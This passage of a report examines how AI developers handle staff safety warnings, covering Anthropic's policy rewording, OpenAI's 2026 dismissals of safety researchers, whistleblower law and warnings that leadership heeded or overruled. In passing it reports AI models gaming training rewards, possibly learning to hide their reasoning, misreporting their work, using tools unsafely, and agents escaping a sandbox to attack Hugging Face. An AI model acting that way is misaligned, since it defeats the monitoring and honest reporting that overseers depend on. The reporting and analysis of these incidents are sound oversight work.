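Anthropic can also narrow what counts as a breach by rewording a threshold. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" people trying to make them. The AI must now be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may significantly help the relevant groups but concluded that they don't meet the new threshold. An employee with good evidence of such help could have argued under the old wording that Anthropic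 had crossed the threshold without admitting it, but the same evidence is not enough under the new wording. Anthropic says it changed the threshold to more closely match the threat that concerns it.

Anthropic (2026) defended the rewrite in the post that introduced version 3.0, arguing that its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous. It added that governments had moved slowly and that the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its old structure and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would easily comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. It also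 argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. In April 2026 it added a note that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

GovAI accepted much of this. It thought honesty about constraints was better, on balance, than commitments Anthropic wouldn't follow in practice. But it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and it noted that the new Risk Reports and roadmap still rely largely on Anthropic's own account.

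The defence is a good argument against making promises the company expects to break, but it doesn't answer the objection about reporting. If Anthropic had kept the commitment to pause and then broken it, an employee could have reported the breach, and Anthropic would have had to tell the board promptly after confirming it. Under version 3.4, the directors would more likely learn of the same decision from the executives who made it. They would also receive internal feedback on the Risk Report, which might include the employee's objection, but Anthropic wouldn't have to investigate.

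Anthropic could reply that if it often broke a promise, staff would soon learn that reports change nothing. But that holds only if Anthropic would have broken the promise, and the prospect of a formal report to the board might have helped prevent that.

The company has therefore strengthened its reporting procedure while removing some of the firm rules that staff could have accused it of breaking. Staff now have a second recipient for reports, a fixed quarterly update to the board and an informal way to ask questions.

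### Clauses at other companies

The table compares other companies, based on findings by Stelling and colleagues, findings by AIWI, and OpenAI's own framework. A dash means none of these documents describes the feature. The company may still have it, since large employers commonly run general hotlines that their safety frameworks don't mention.

| Company | Who may report | Anonymous reports | Recipient | Route to the board | Published record of use |
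|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff, and apparently some outside partners | Yes | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; a director if the report concerns the officer | Quarterly update; prompt notice of confirmed, material cases | Informal information only |
| OpenAI | Any employee | – | Whoever handles reports under its Raising Concerns Policy | – | None |
| Google DeepMind | – | – | – | – | None |
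| Meta | – | – | – | – | None |
| Microsoft | Staff | Yes | Its existing channels for concerns | – | – |
| Amazon | – | – | – | – | – |
| xAI | Staff | – | Government agencies, for imminent threats to public safety | – | None |

OpenAI's board has a committee that can demand information from leadership, but this general oversight power helps with an employee's report only if the directors already know what to ask for.

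xAI's entry is unusual because the protection it describes covers reports to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. An employee who uses it is whistleblowing, not escalating. Such protection may be more valuable than an internal channel when leadership itself is the problem. It gives less help to someone whose concern is serious but not imminent, such as a manager who keeps postponing an evaluation.

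G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, promises channels for reporting security incidents and compliance problems. Employees may report potential noncompliance anonymously, and G42 promises to address their reports promptly. Its wording is broader than Anthropic's in that it also covers security incidents, so an employee can report that something has gone wrong without showing that the company broke a commitment.

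### How outsiders have rated the clauses

Stelling and colleagues included "speak-up culture" among their 65 criteria. One researcher scored each company's published framework on governance, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and two others checked the scores for consistency. Anthropic and G42 scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. OpenAI lost marks because its framework refers to a whistleblower policy without committing to non-retaliation. The researchers report that eight companies scored 10% or below, but with five of the twelve companies scoring higher, the correct number is probably seven, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

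The scores cover what each company has written in one document, so a promise against retaliation in OpenAI's separate Raising Concerns Policy would not have counted. The researchers assessed whether a commitment exists, not how well it works. They graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so its score reflects neither the stronger procedure nor the weaker commitments of version 3. They disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, one of the two with the highest score.

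xAI's record shows how far a good score can be from practice. Stelling and colleagues note that the company released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers describe a model's tests and limits, although its framework committed it to share evaluation results. On the face of it, an xAI employee could have reported this as noncompliance. No public record shows whether anyone did.

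AIWI instead rates companies on openness. The first level requires a company to publish its whistleblowing policy, and the second requires it to also publish how often people use the system and with what results. As of December 2025, only two of six major developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had reached the first level. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024 after a series of scandals, and AIWI credited Anthropic with being the first to publish without such pressure or a regulator's demand. Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published nothing or only fragments. AIWI campaigns for companies to publish these policies, so it has reason to stress the importance of publication, but the facts are easy to check. It planned to judge the quality of the two published policies later, using a method from the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International.

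The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, publishes a broader AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues describe it as using 33 indicators in six areas and covering subjects such as safety research and model cards. Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta on the Index, but Stelling and colleagues place Meta one percentage point ahead because its framework contains more explicit commitments. An employee who wants to know whether a particular reporting channel is safe will learn little from an overall grade that combines so many subjects.

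### What is known about reports and their outcomes

The public knows almost nothing about how employees have used these clauses. No AI company had reached AIWI's second level by December 2025. According to AIWI, Anthropic informally shared some information about the use of its system during a review with METR, and AIWI urged the company to publish such information regularly. Anthropic has committed to monitor its compliance with its reporting policy through internal and external reviews, but AIWI had no details of what Anthropic would measure.

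Outsiders can't tell from Anthropic's published accounts of its own failures whether its noncompliance-reporting clause has ever brought a breach to light. In its review of the policy's first year, the company listed late and weak evaluations but didn't explain whether an employee reported them or a compliance check found them.

Anthropic also commissions an outside organisation about once a year to check whether it has followed its main procedures. The reviewers could count the noncompliance reports, see how long each investigation took and confirm that the board received its quarterly updates. But the review covers only procedure, so the reviewers might find that Anthropic investigated every report on time but not check whether its conclusions were right.

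AIWI suggests companies publish the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied reporters were. A large share of anonymous reports may mean that staff don't trust the company enough to give their names. The number of reports means little alone, as with hospitals' error counts, but outsiders could compare it with the breaches Anthropic discovered in other ways. If employees knew about several of those breaches but reported none, the clause would be failing, even if it were well written.

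## Retaliation, dismissal and confidentiality rules

Retaliation is punishing a person for reporting a concern, for example by dismissing or demoting them. Several AI companies promise staff that they won't retaliate, but retaliation is hard to prove. An employer may dismiss someone who has raised a concern if it does so for another reason, and few employers admit to retaliating, so disputes are usually about the employer's motive.

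Confidentiality rules make the motive for a dismissal harder to establish. Suppose a researcher thinks a new model is hiding its reasoning and shows an outside expert a chart to check. She has raised a concern, but she has also leaked information about an unreleased model. If the company dismisses her, it can truthfully say that she broke its rules, though she may also be right that nobody would have minded if the chart had been reassuring.

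### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on October 1, 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Balesni and Korbak wanted AI companies to keep their models' chains of thought readable, and had led a 2025 paper on the subject before they joined OpenAI. In summer 2026, staff at several companies were discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt these designs. Balesni posted it in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist,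 Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a director and a senior executive. He also says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and had argued internally that METR would not get enough access. According to OpenAI, Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app. Wang had signed a letter in July calling for slower AI development.

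On September 1 the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, questioning several employees and asking the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

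The researchers say they received no written explanation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quote posts in which the researchers described what OpenAI had told them.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's reply |
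|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had done wrong |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details from what he sent |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and told the executive at once |

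OpenAI says all three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself. Its research leaders wrote that they "do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns". All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

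OpenAI has not publicly said what information each researcher allegedly mishandled or who received it. It says it generally keeps employment matters private. This protects former staff as well as the company, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the allegation. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on October 29 asking what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They asked for answers by November 13.

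### Whether the dismissals were retaliation

Courts that judge such disputes commonly look at the timing of a dismissal, the consistency of the employer's explanation, and its treatment of other people who did the same thing. The timing doesn't help here, because the dismissals came soon after both the researchers' arguments and the leak. The explanations for Wang's dismissal are hard to reconcile. She says OpenAI cited her access to the inbox, while OpenAI says the access was not the problem. There may be another reason, but OpenAI has not given one.

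The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rule. Suppose 20 employees had broken it by messaging outsiders on Signal, and 10 of them were outspoken about safety. If OpenAI had picked three of the 20 at random, the chance that all three were outspoken would be about one in ten. If 100 employees had broken the rule and only 10 were outspoken, the chance would be below one in a thousand. The first case is probably more realistic, because people who care about safety are more likely to write to safety researchers. OpenAI has not said how many of the employees it questioned had used Signal in this way and kept their jobs.

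Some evidence favours the company. Its research leaders publicly agreed with the researchers that companies should preserve their ability to monitor models, so the three were not defending an idea that OpenAI officially rejects. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and he may be right, but they also destroy records that either he or OpenAI could have used to prove whether a leak took place.

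Public evidence doesn't establish OpenAI's motive. Whatever the motive, the dismissals could discourage other staff, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell how to avoid it. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing individuals by publishing rules on what staff may tell outside safety researchers and which apps they may use to do so. Its leaders promised to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. If Wang's account is complete, opening the email was such a mistake, and she reported it immediately.

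### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that the company was poorly protected against espionage, especially by China. After a major security incident, he shared it with the board. *OpenAI #8*, a post by the blogger Zvi, reports Aschenbrenner's claim that the human resources department then gave him an official warning for sharing it and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist.

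Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that OpenAI dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. The alleged leak was a brainstorming document that he had shared with three outside researchers about six months earlier. He called it harmless. Before his dismissal, investigators asked him about his views on security, his team's loyalty to the company, and what he had done when the board removed Altman in November 2023. He says OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if not for the security memo, according to *OpenAI #8*.

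An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns had not led to his departure, and that the company had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. Her statement did not answer his claim about the warning.

His account comes from one side, and nobody has published a record of the meetings. If it is accurate, OpenAI punished him for taking the memo to its own directors, which is escalation in the strictest sense. Other employees would learn from such a warning to let executives decide what the board hears.

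In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

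Several dismissals of this kind are more suspicious than one, but OpenAI employs many people who argue about safety, and it would sometimes dismiss one of them for an ordinary reason. The cases that reach the press are also those where the dismissed person had a dispute to report.

### Agreements not to criticise the company

A confidentiality agreement forbids people to reveal certain information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even criticism based only on public facts. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked there on AI governance, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million.

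After Vox reported the terms, Altman said that he had not known about them and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take it back. The company dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

Such an agreement takes effect when someone leaves, but it can weaken warnings inside the company, because a manager can more safely ignore an employee who cannot complain publicly after resigning.

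In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted. They asked companies for four commitments:

- Not to use agreements that forbid criticism over risks.
- To let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation.
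- To support a culture of open criticism.
- Not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline might meet part of the second request, but not its demand for an independent recipient. The fourth request is the most contentious, because it leaves employees to judge when the internal channels have failed. An employee whose concern the company properly considered and rejected may still believe the channels failed.

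The following month, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, alleging that they were illegal because they discouraged staff from reporting to federal authorities (Reuters, *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*, 2024). Senator Charles Grassley pressed the company on the same subject (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024). In a separate letter, other senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and asked whether it followed such policies itself (Office of Senator Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*).

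### Dangers that break no American law

Most American employees work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid some reasons, but most protect people who report illegal conduct or a specific kind of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. An engineer who reports that a new model is dangerously good at deceiving its monitors may be reporting neither. The Right to Warn signatories made this point in 2024, noting that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

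Legal protection also depends on who receives the disclosure. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote after the October dismissals that California's existing law protects disclosures to the government, to law enforcement or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes him and concludes that the three researchers probably would not qualify as whistleblowers on the facts then known. Bullock thought the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private groups, but added that this did not make the dismissals right.

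The researchers could still argue that OpenAI really dismissed them for what they had said inside the company. But they had been debating model design, and it isn't clear that any American law requires a model to write down its reasoning. California's SB 53, which protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, only partly closes this gap in legal protection.

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. An employee reporting such a failure would not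 have to identify a broken statute.

The bill as introduced protects reports to regulators, to members of Congress and to people inside the company with authority to investigate. It also makes motive easier to prove. An employee would have to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

Balesni's talks with a director and an executive might therefore have counted as protected reports, if he reasonably believed that the opaque designs posed such a danger. His and Korbak's messages to Greenblatt would not have counted. OpenAI could still have dismissed both of them over the messages, but it would have had to produce its evidence.

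Grassley tried to pass the bill without a formal vote in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so if this one does not pass by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The European directive

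The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since August 2026, the AI Act has extended this protection to people who report breaches of the Act itself. The directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff who have reasonable grounds to believe what they report is true. They can go to the authorities without first reporting inside the company.

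Companies with at least 50 workers must provide an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and reply on its substance within three months. If an employee reports a breach and then suffers harm at work, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had another, justified reason. An employer can't use a confidentiality agreement to remove these rights.

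The AI Act also makes it illegal for developers to ignore some dangers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including the risk of losing control of a model. An employee who finds that her company has ignored evidence of such a risk could report a breach of the Act, whereas in the United States she might have no law to cite.

Still, the directive would probably not have helped the three OpenAI researchers. A private message to an outside researcher is neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure, and the directive protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public or a failure by the authorities to act. EU countries also apply the directive through their own laws, so an engineer employed in San Francisco could not count on it.

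### The case for strict confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to punish leaks. The design of a leading model can be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and a hostile government could use a stolen model without its safeguards. Aschenbrenner's memo called for better protection of these secrets. In October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of planting a recording device in a conference room used by the company's leaders, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). He has not been convicted, but companies have to consider that an employee may be working for someone else.

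Leaks can make AI more dangerous even when the leaker means well. If a researcher reveals how a company built a powerful model with hidden reasoning, competitors may copy the design she wanted to stop. Pachocki worried publicly about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor.

A company also can't let each employee decide which outsiders are trustworthy. Greenblatt was a respected safety researcher, and METR had contracted him for an official investigation, but a confidentiality rule also has to cover less careful recipients.

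These arguments justify protecting a limited set of technical secrets, but not hiding whether a company tested a model or ignored a warning, which a competitor could hardly use. In its arrangement with METR, Anthropic tells employees to share information with METR's staff except in listed categories such as model architectures. An employee can check such a list before speaking, so she would know if she were breaking the rule, and the company would have more trouble using it as a pretext.

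OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors are narrower. Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. According to Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the dismissed researchers objected that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Requiring confirmation protects OpenAI against mistaken or malicious claims, but it also gives the company influence over what the public learns from its staff.

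### Whether internal channels work

The best-known study of internal reporting is *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. They obtained anonymised records of more than a million reports by employees of American public companies from NAVEX, the hotline provider that Anthropic also uses. They compared how heavily companies used their reporting systems with what happened to them later.

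Companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements. In an article about the research, Stubben and Welch wrote that each increase of one standard deviation in reporting was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average company and one that receives more reports than five-sixths of its peers. The result fits Amy Edmondson's finding in hospitals that a high number of reports can be a sign of openness.

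The study can't show that the hotlines caused the difference. Stubben and Welch didn't randomly assign companies to encourage reporting, and a well-run company may receive more reports and break fewer laws. All the companies had bought a system from the same provider, so the study reveals little about those without one. Most hotline reports concern matters such as harassment or theft, which can lead to a lawsuit within a few years. An AI company could ignore a serious danger for years without being sued, because the danger might not yet have harmed anyone or involved breaking any law.

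Reporting can also harm the employee's career. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person said they had been dismissed, had quit under pressure or had been given significantly different duties. These were public scandals, so the figure probably overstates the risk of an ordinary internal report. It may be closer to the risk for someone whose concern could stop a major product release.

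No comparable figures exist for AI companies. Over a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed the July letter calling for slower development, which suggests that many feel able to criticise the industry in public. But signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is much safer than reporting one's own manager, so the letter is weak evidence of how many would use a hotline.

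## When leadership is told: warnings acted on and warnings overruled

An employee can warn senior executives, suffer no retaliation and still find that nothing changes. Leadership has heard a warning when someone with authority has received and understood it, but the warning has influence only if it changes what leadership does. An executive may examine a warning and reject it for good reasons, so a lack of influence isn't always a failure.

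It is easier to prove that leadership heard a warning than that the warning influenced them. An executive's reply to an email proves they heard it, but whether it influenced them depends on what they would have done anyway. For example, OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring in August 2026, months after two employees had complained that it was inadequate. But its agents had attacked Hugging Face by then, so the employees' warning probably had little to do with the expansion, even though it gave them much of what they wanted.

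### The deaf effect

Researchers who study failing software projects use the term "deaf effect" for cases in which a decision-maker fails to hear, ignores or overrules a report of bad news and continues with the project. In *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006), Michael Cuellar, Mark Keil and Roy Johnson asked people to play a manager who receives a report that a project is in trouble. Participants were less willing to continue when the person reporting the trouble seemed credible.

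Arno Nuijten, Mark Keil and Harry Commandeur found in *Collaborative Partner or Opponent* (2016) that decision-makers took an auditor's warning more seriously when they saw the auditor as a partner. An employee at an AI company who is known for opposing releases may therefore have less influence than a colleague with the same evidence.

People can be less responsive to warnings about a decision they made themselves. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), business students chose which division of a company should receive research money and then learned that it had done badly. They gave it more money in the next round than did students who had inherited someone else's choice. An executive who has promised a release date is in a similar position.

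The researchers in these experiments decided in advance that the project was going badly. A real executive doesn't know which projects are failing, and some who seem to ignore warnings are right to continue. The experiments show what makes people discount a warning, but not how often they are wrong to do so.

### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

In late 2023, Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, spent some of his spare time testing Copilot Designer, the company's image generator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. He found that it produced violent and sexualised images even from harmless requests, and he reported this inside Microsoft that December. He wanted the company to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards.

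By his account, Microsoft referred him to OpenAI and kept the product available. He published an open letter to OpenAI's board, then deleted it when Microsoft's lawyers told him to. In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's own directors. Microsoft told CNBC that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns under its policies. OpenAI had said earlier that a technique he reported did not bypass its safety systems.

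Most of this account comes from Jones, but he gave his name and published his letters, and CNBC reproduced some of the images. Within days of CNBC's report, Microsoft blocked several of the requests he had used as examples, but it did not withdraw the product. Managers had known about the problem for three months, so the press coverage probably prompted the change.

### The emails about monitoring at OpenAI

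In *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (New York Times, September 29, 2026), Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack, fearing that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

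The reporters had seen the messages, which makes this better evidence than an employee's memory of a meeting. The claim that OpenAI then added no security protocols comes from the workers, who spoke anonymously. In the full article, which DT Next republished, two employees say that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months and that leadership dismissed the concerns or acted too slowly. These two employees may be the ones who wrote the emails.

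OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognised "a need to move faster". He did not dispute the emails in his published reply. The New York Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

OpenAI's executives gave the employees a reason, so "overruled" is more accurate than the headline's "ignored." The reason was about the schedule and didn't address whether the monitoring was good enough. OpenAI later gave a better one in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), explaining that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It is unclear whether anyone told the employees this.

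Outsiders had similar experiences. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had broken into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, replied that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. His first reaction fits the finding that people discount warnings from those they see as opponents, though the company later responded to the warning.

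### Security warnings to OpenAI's leaders and board

In early November 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had been warning leadership about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said employees had taken their concerns to top executives and the board. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo was one such warning. Some employees came to believe management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security, according to The Indian Express's version of the story.

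The sources described complaints more than specific requests. Their main concern was that information was too widely available inside the company. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their work. Three sources added that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the sandboxes where it tested models.

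OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly and has restricted access to sensitive work. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, the executive leading a new security effort, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto it, according to one source. But OpenAI's agents had escaped from a sandbox the month before, so the warnings may have had little influence on the timing. Reuters did not report what the directors did with the warnings they received.

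OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann answered that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job". The company said that the shared repository did not contain all its code or its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It said it kept much of its most sensitive work separately under strict controls.

Some former employees seemed to see the arrest of an OpenAI engineer in October as confirming their fears. Prosecutors say he used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, the kind of access the employees had worried about. But tighter control of the code would not have kept a recording device out of a conference room.

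### The training pauses of 2026

Leadership has also slowed a model's release because of internal findings. OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

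*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. After more tests, OpenAI decided that Astra met this threshold but that its new safeguards were sufficient for release.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run until August 28. The company said these measures responded to both the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra, so an internal finding was only part of the reason. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the pause a positive sign,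 and that several senior safety staff had recently left the company.

Anthropic's best example of acting on a warning came before any public incident. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company saw a model gaming its training rewards and writing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

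By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its staff could check them. It also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their own chains of thought, which might teach them to hide their reasoning. In April it stopped all changes to its main set of training environments for about a month. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments and removed those environments until they were fixed.

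That same month, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than it could improve its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before it could return to its earlier work. These measures did not cover the outside organisations that tested Anthropic's models, where the breaches it disclosed in July had occurred. After disclosing them, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning.

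Neither company stopped all development. The LessWrong post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes the pauses as substantial but limited to the work that each company could not yet trust. Both accounts come from the companies themselves. Anthropic did not describe the February and April decisions until August 31, when it had reason to show that it had been careful before the summer's incidents.

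### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's researchers had flagged the model's behaviour during tests, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The model had improved in some ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks, but it sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tried to use outside tools even when this could be unsafe.

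Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes her as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and reporting its work to users.

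In the clearest case of an internal finding that had influence, OpenAI dropped a planned launch the day before its annual developer conference, though the public had not yet seen the model misbehave. But the company had spent the summer explaining what its other models had done, and another scandal would have hurt the company. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it.

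### How employees made OpenAI's president back down

OpenAI staff also changed an executive's mind about politics. The company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American group that can spend unlimited money on elections). At a tense meeting in May 2026, employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify the company's connection with the super PAC, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

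On June 1 OpenAI published a statement distancing itself from the group, which pleased some employees. Transformer argued that the statement left out Lehane's role in setting the group up. Brockman's planned second donation of $25 million was a better test of whether leadership had changed course. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported on October 1 that he had told staff he had no plans to make it. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), Semafor's account of the dispute, drew on internal Slack messages.

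This case shows that employees can have influence when many of them object openly. It did not involve a finding, because nobody had to establish that a model was dangerous. It was also an easy concession for the company, because cancelling the donation delayed no product.

### What separates the two groups

The table compares the main cases. A dash means that no published account mentions a written threshold.

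| Warning | Who raised it | Public at the time? | Cost of acting | Written threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful images at Microsoft | One engineer outside the product team | Not at first | Withdrawing a product | – | Some requests blocked after press coverage |
| Weak monitoring at OpenAI | Two employees | No | Computing power and possible delay | – | Tests continued |
| Weak security at OpenAI | Several employees over years | Mostly not | Slower research | – | Gradual changes, with a large effort after July 2026 |
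| Astra's hacking ability | OpenAI's evaluators | No, but the Hugging Face attack was | Delayed training and release | Yes | Development slowed |
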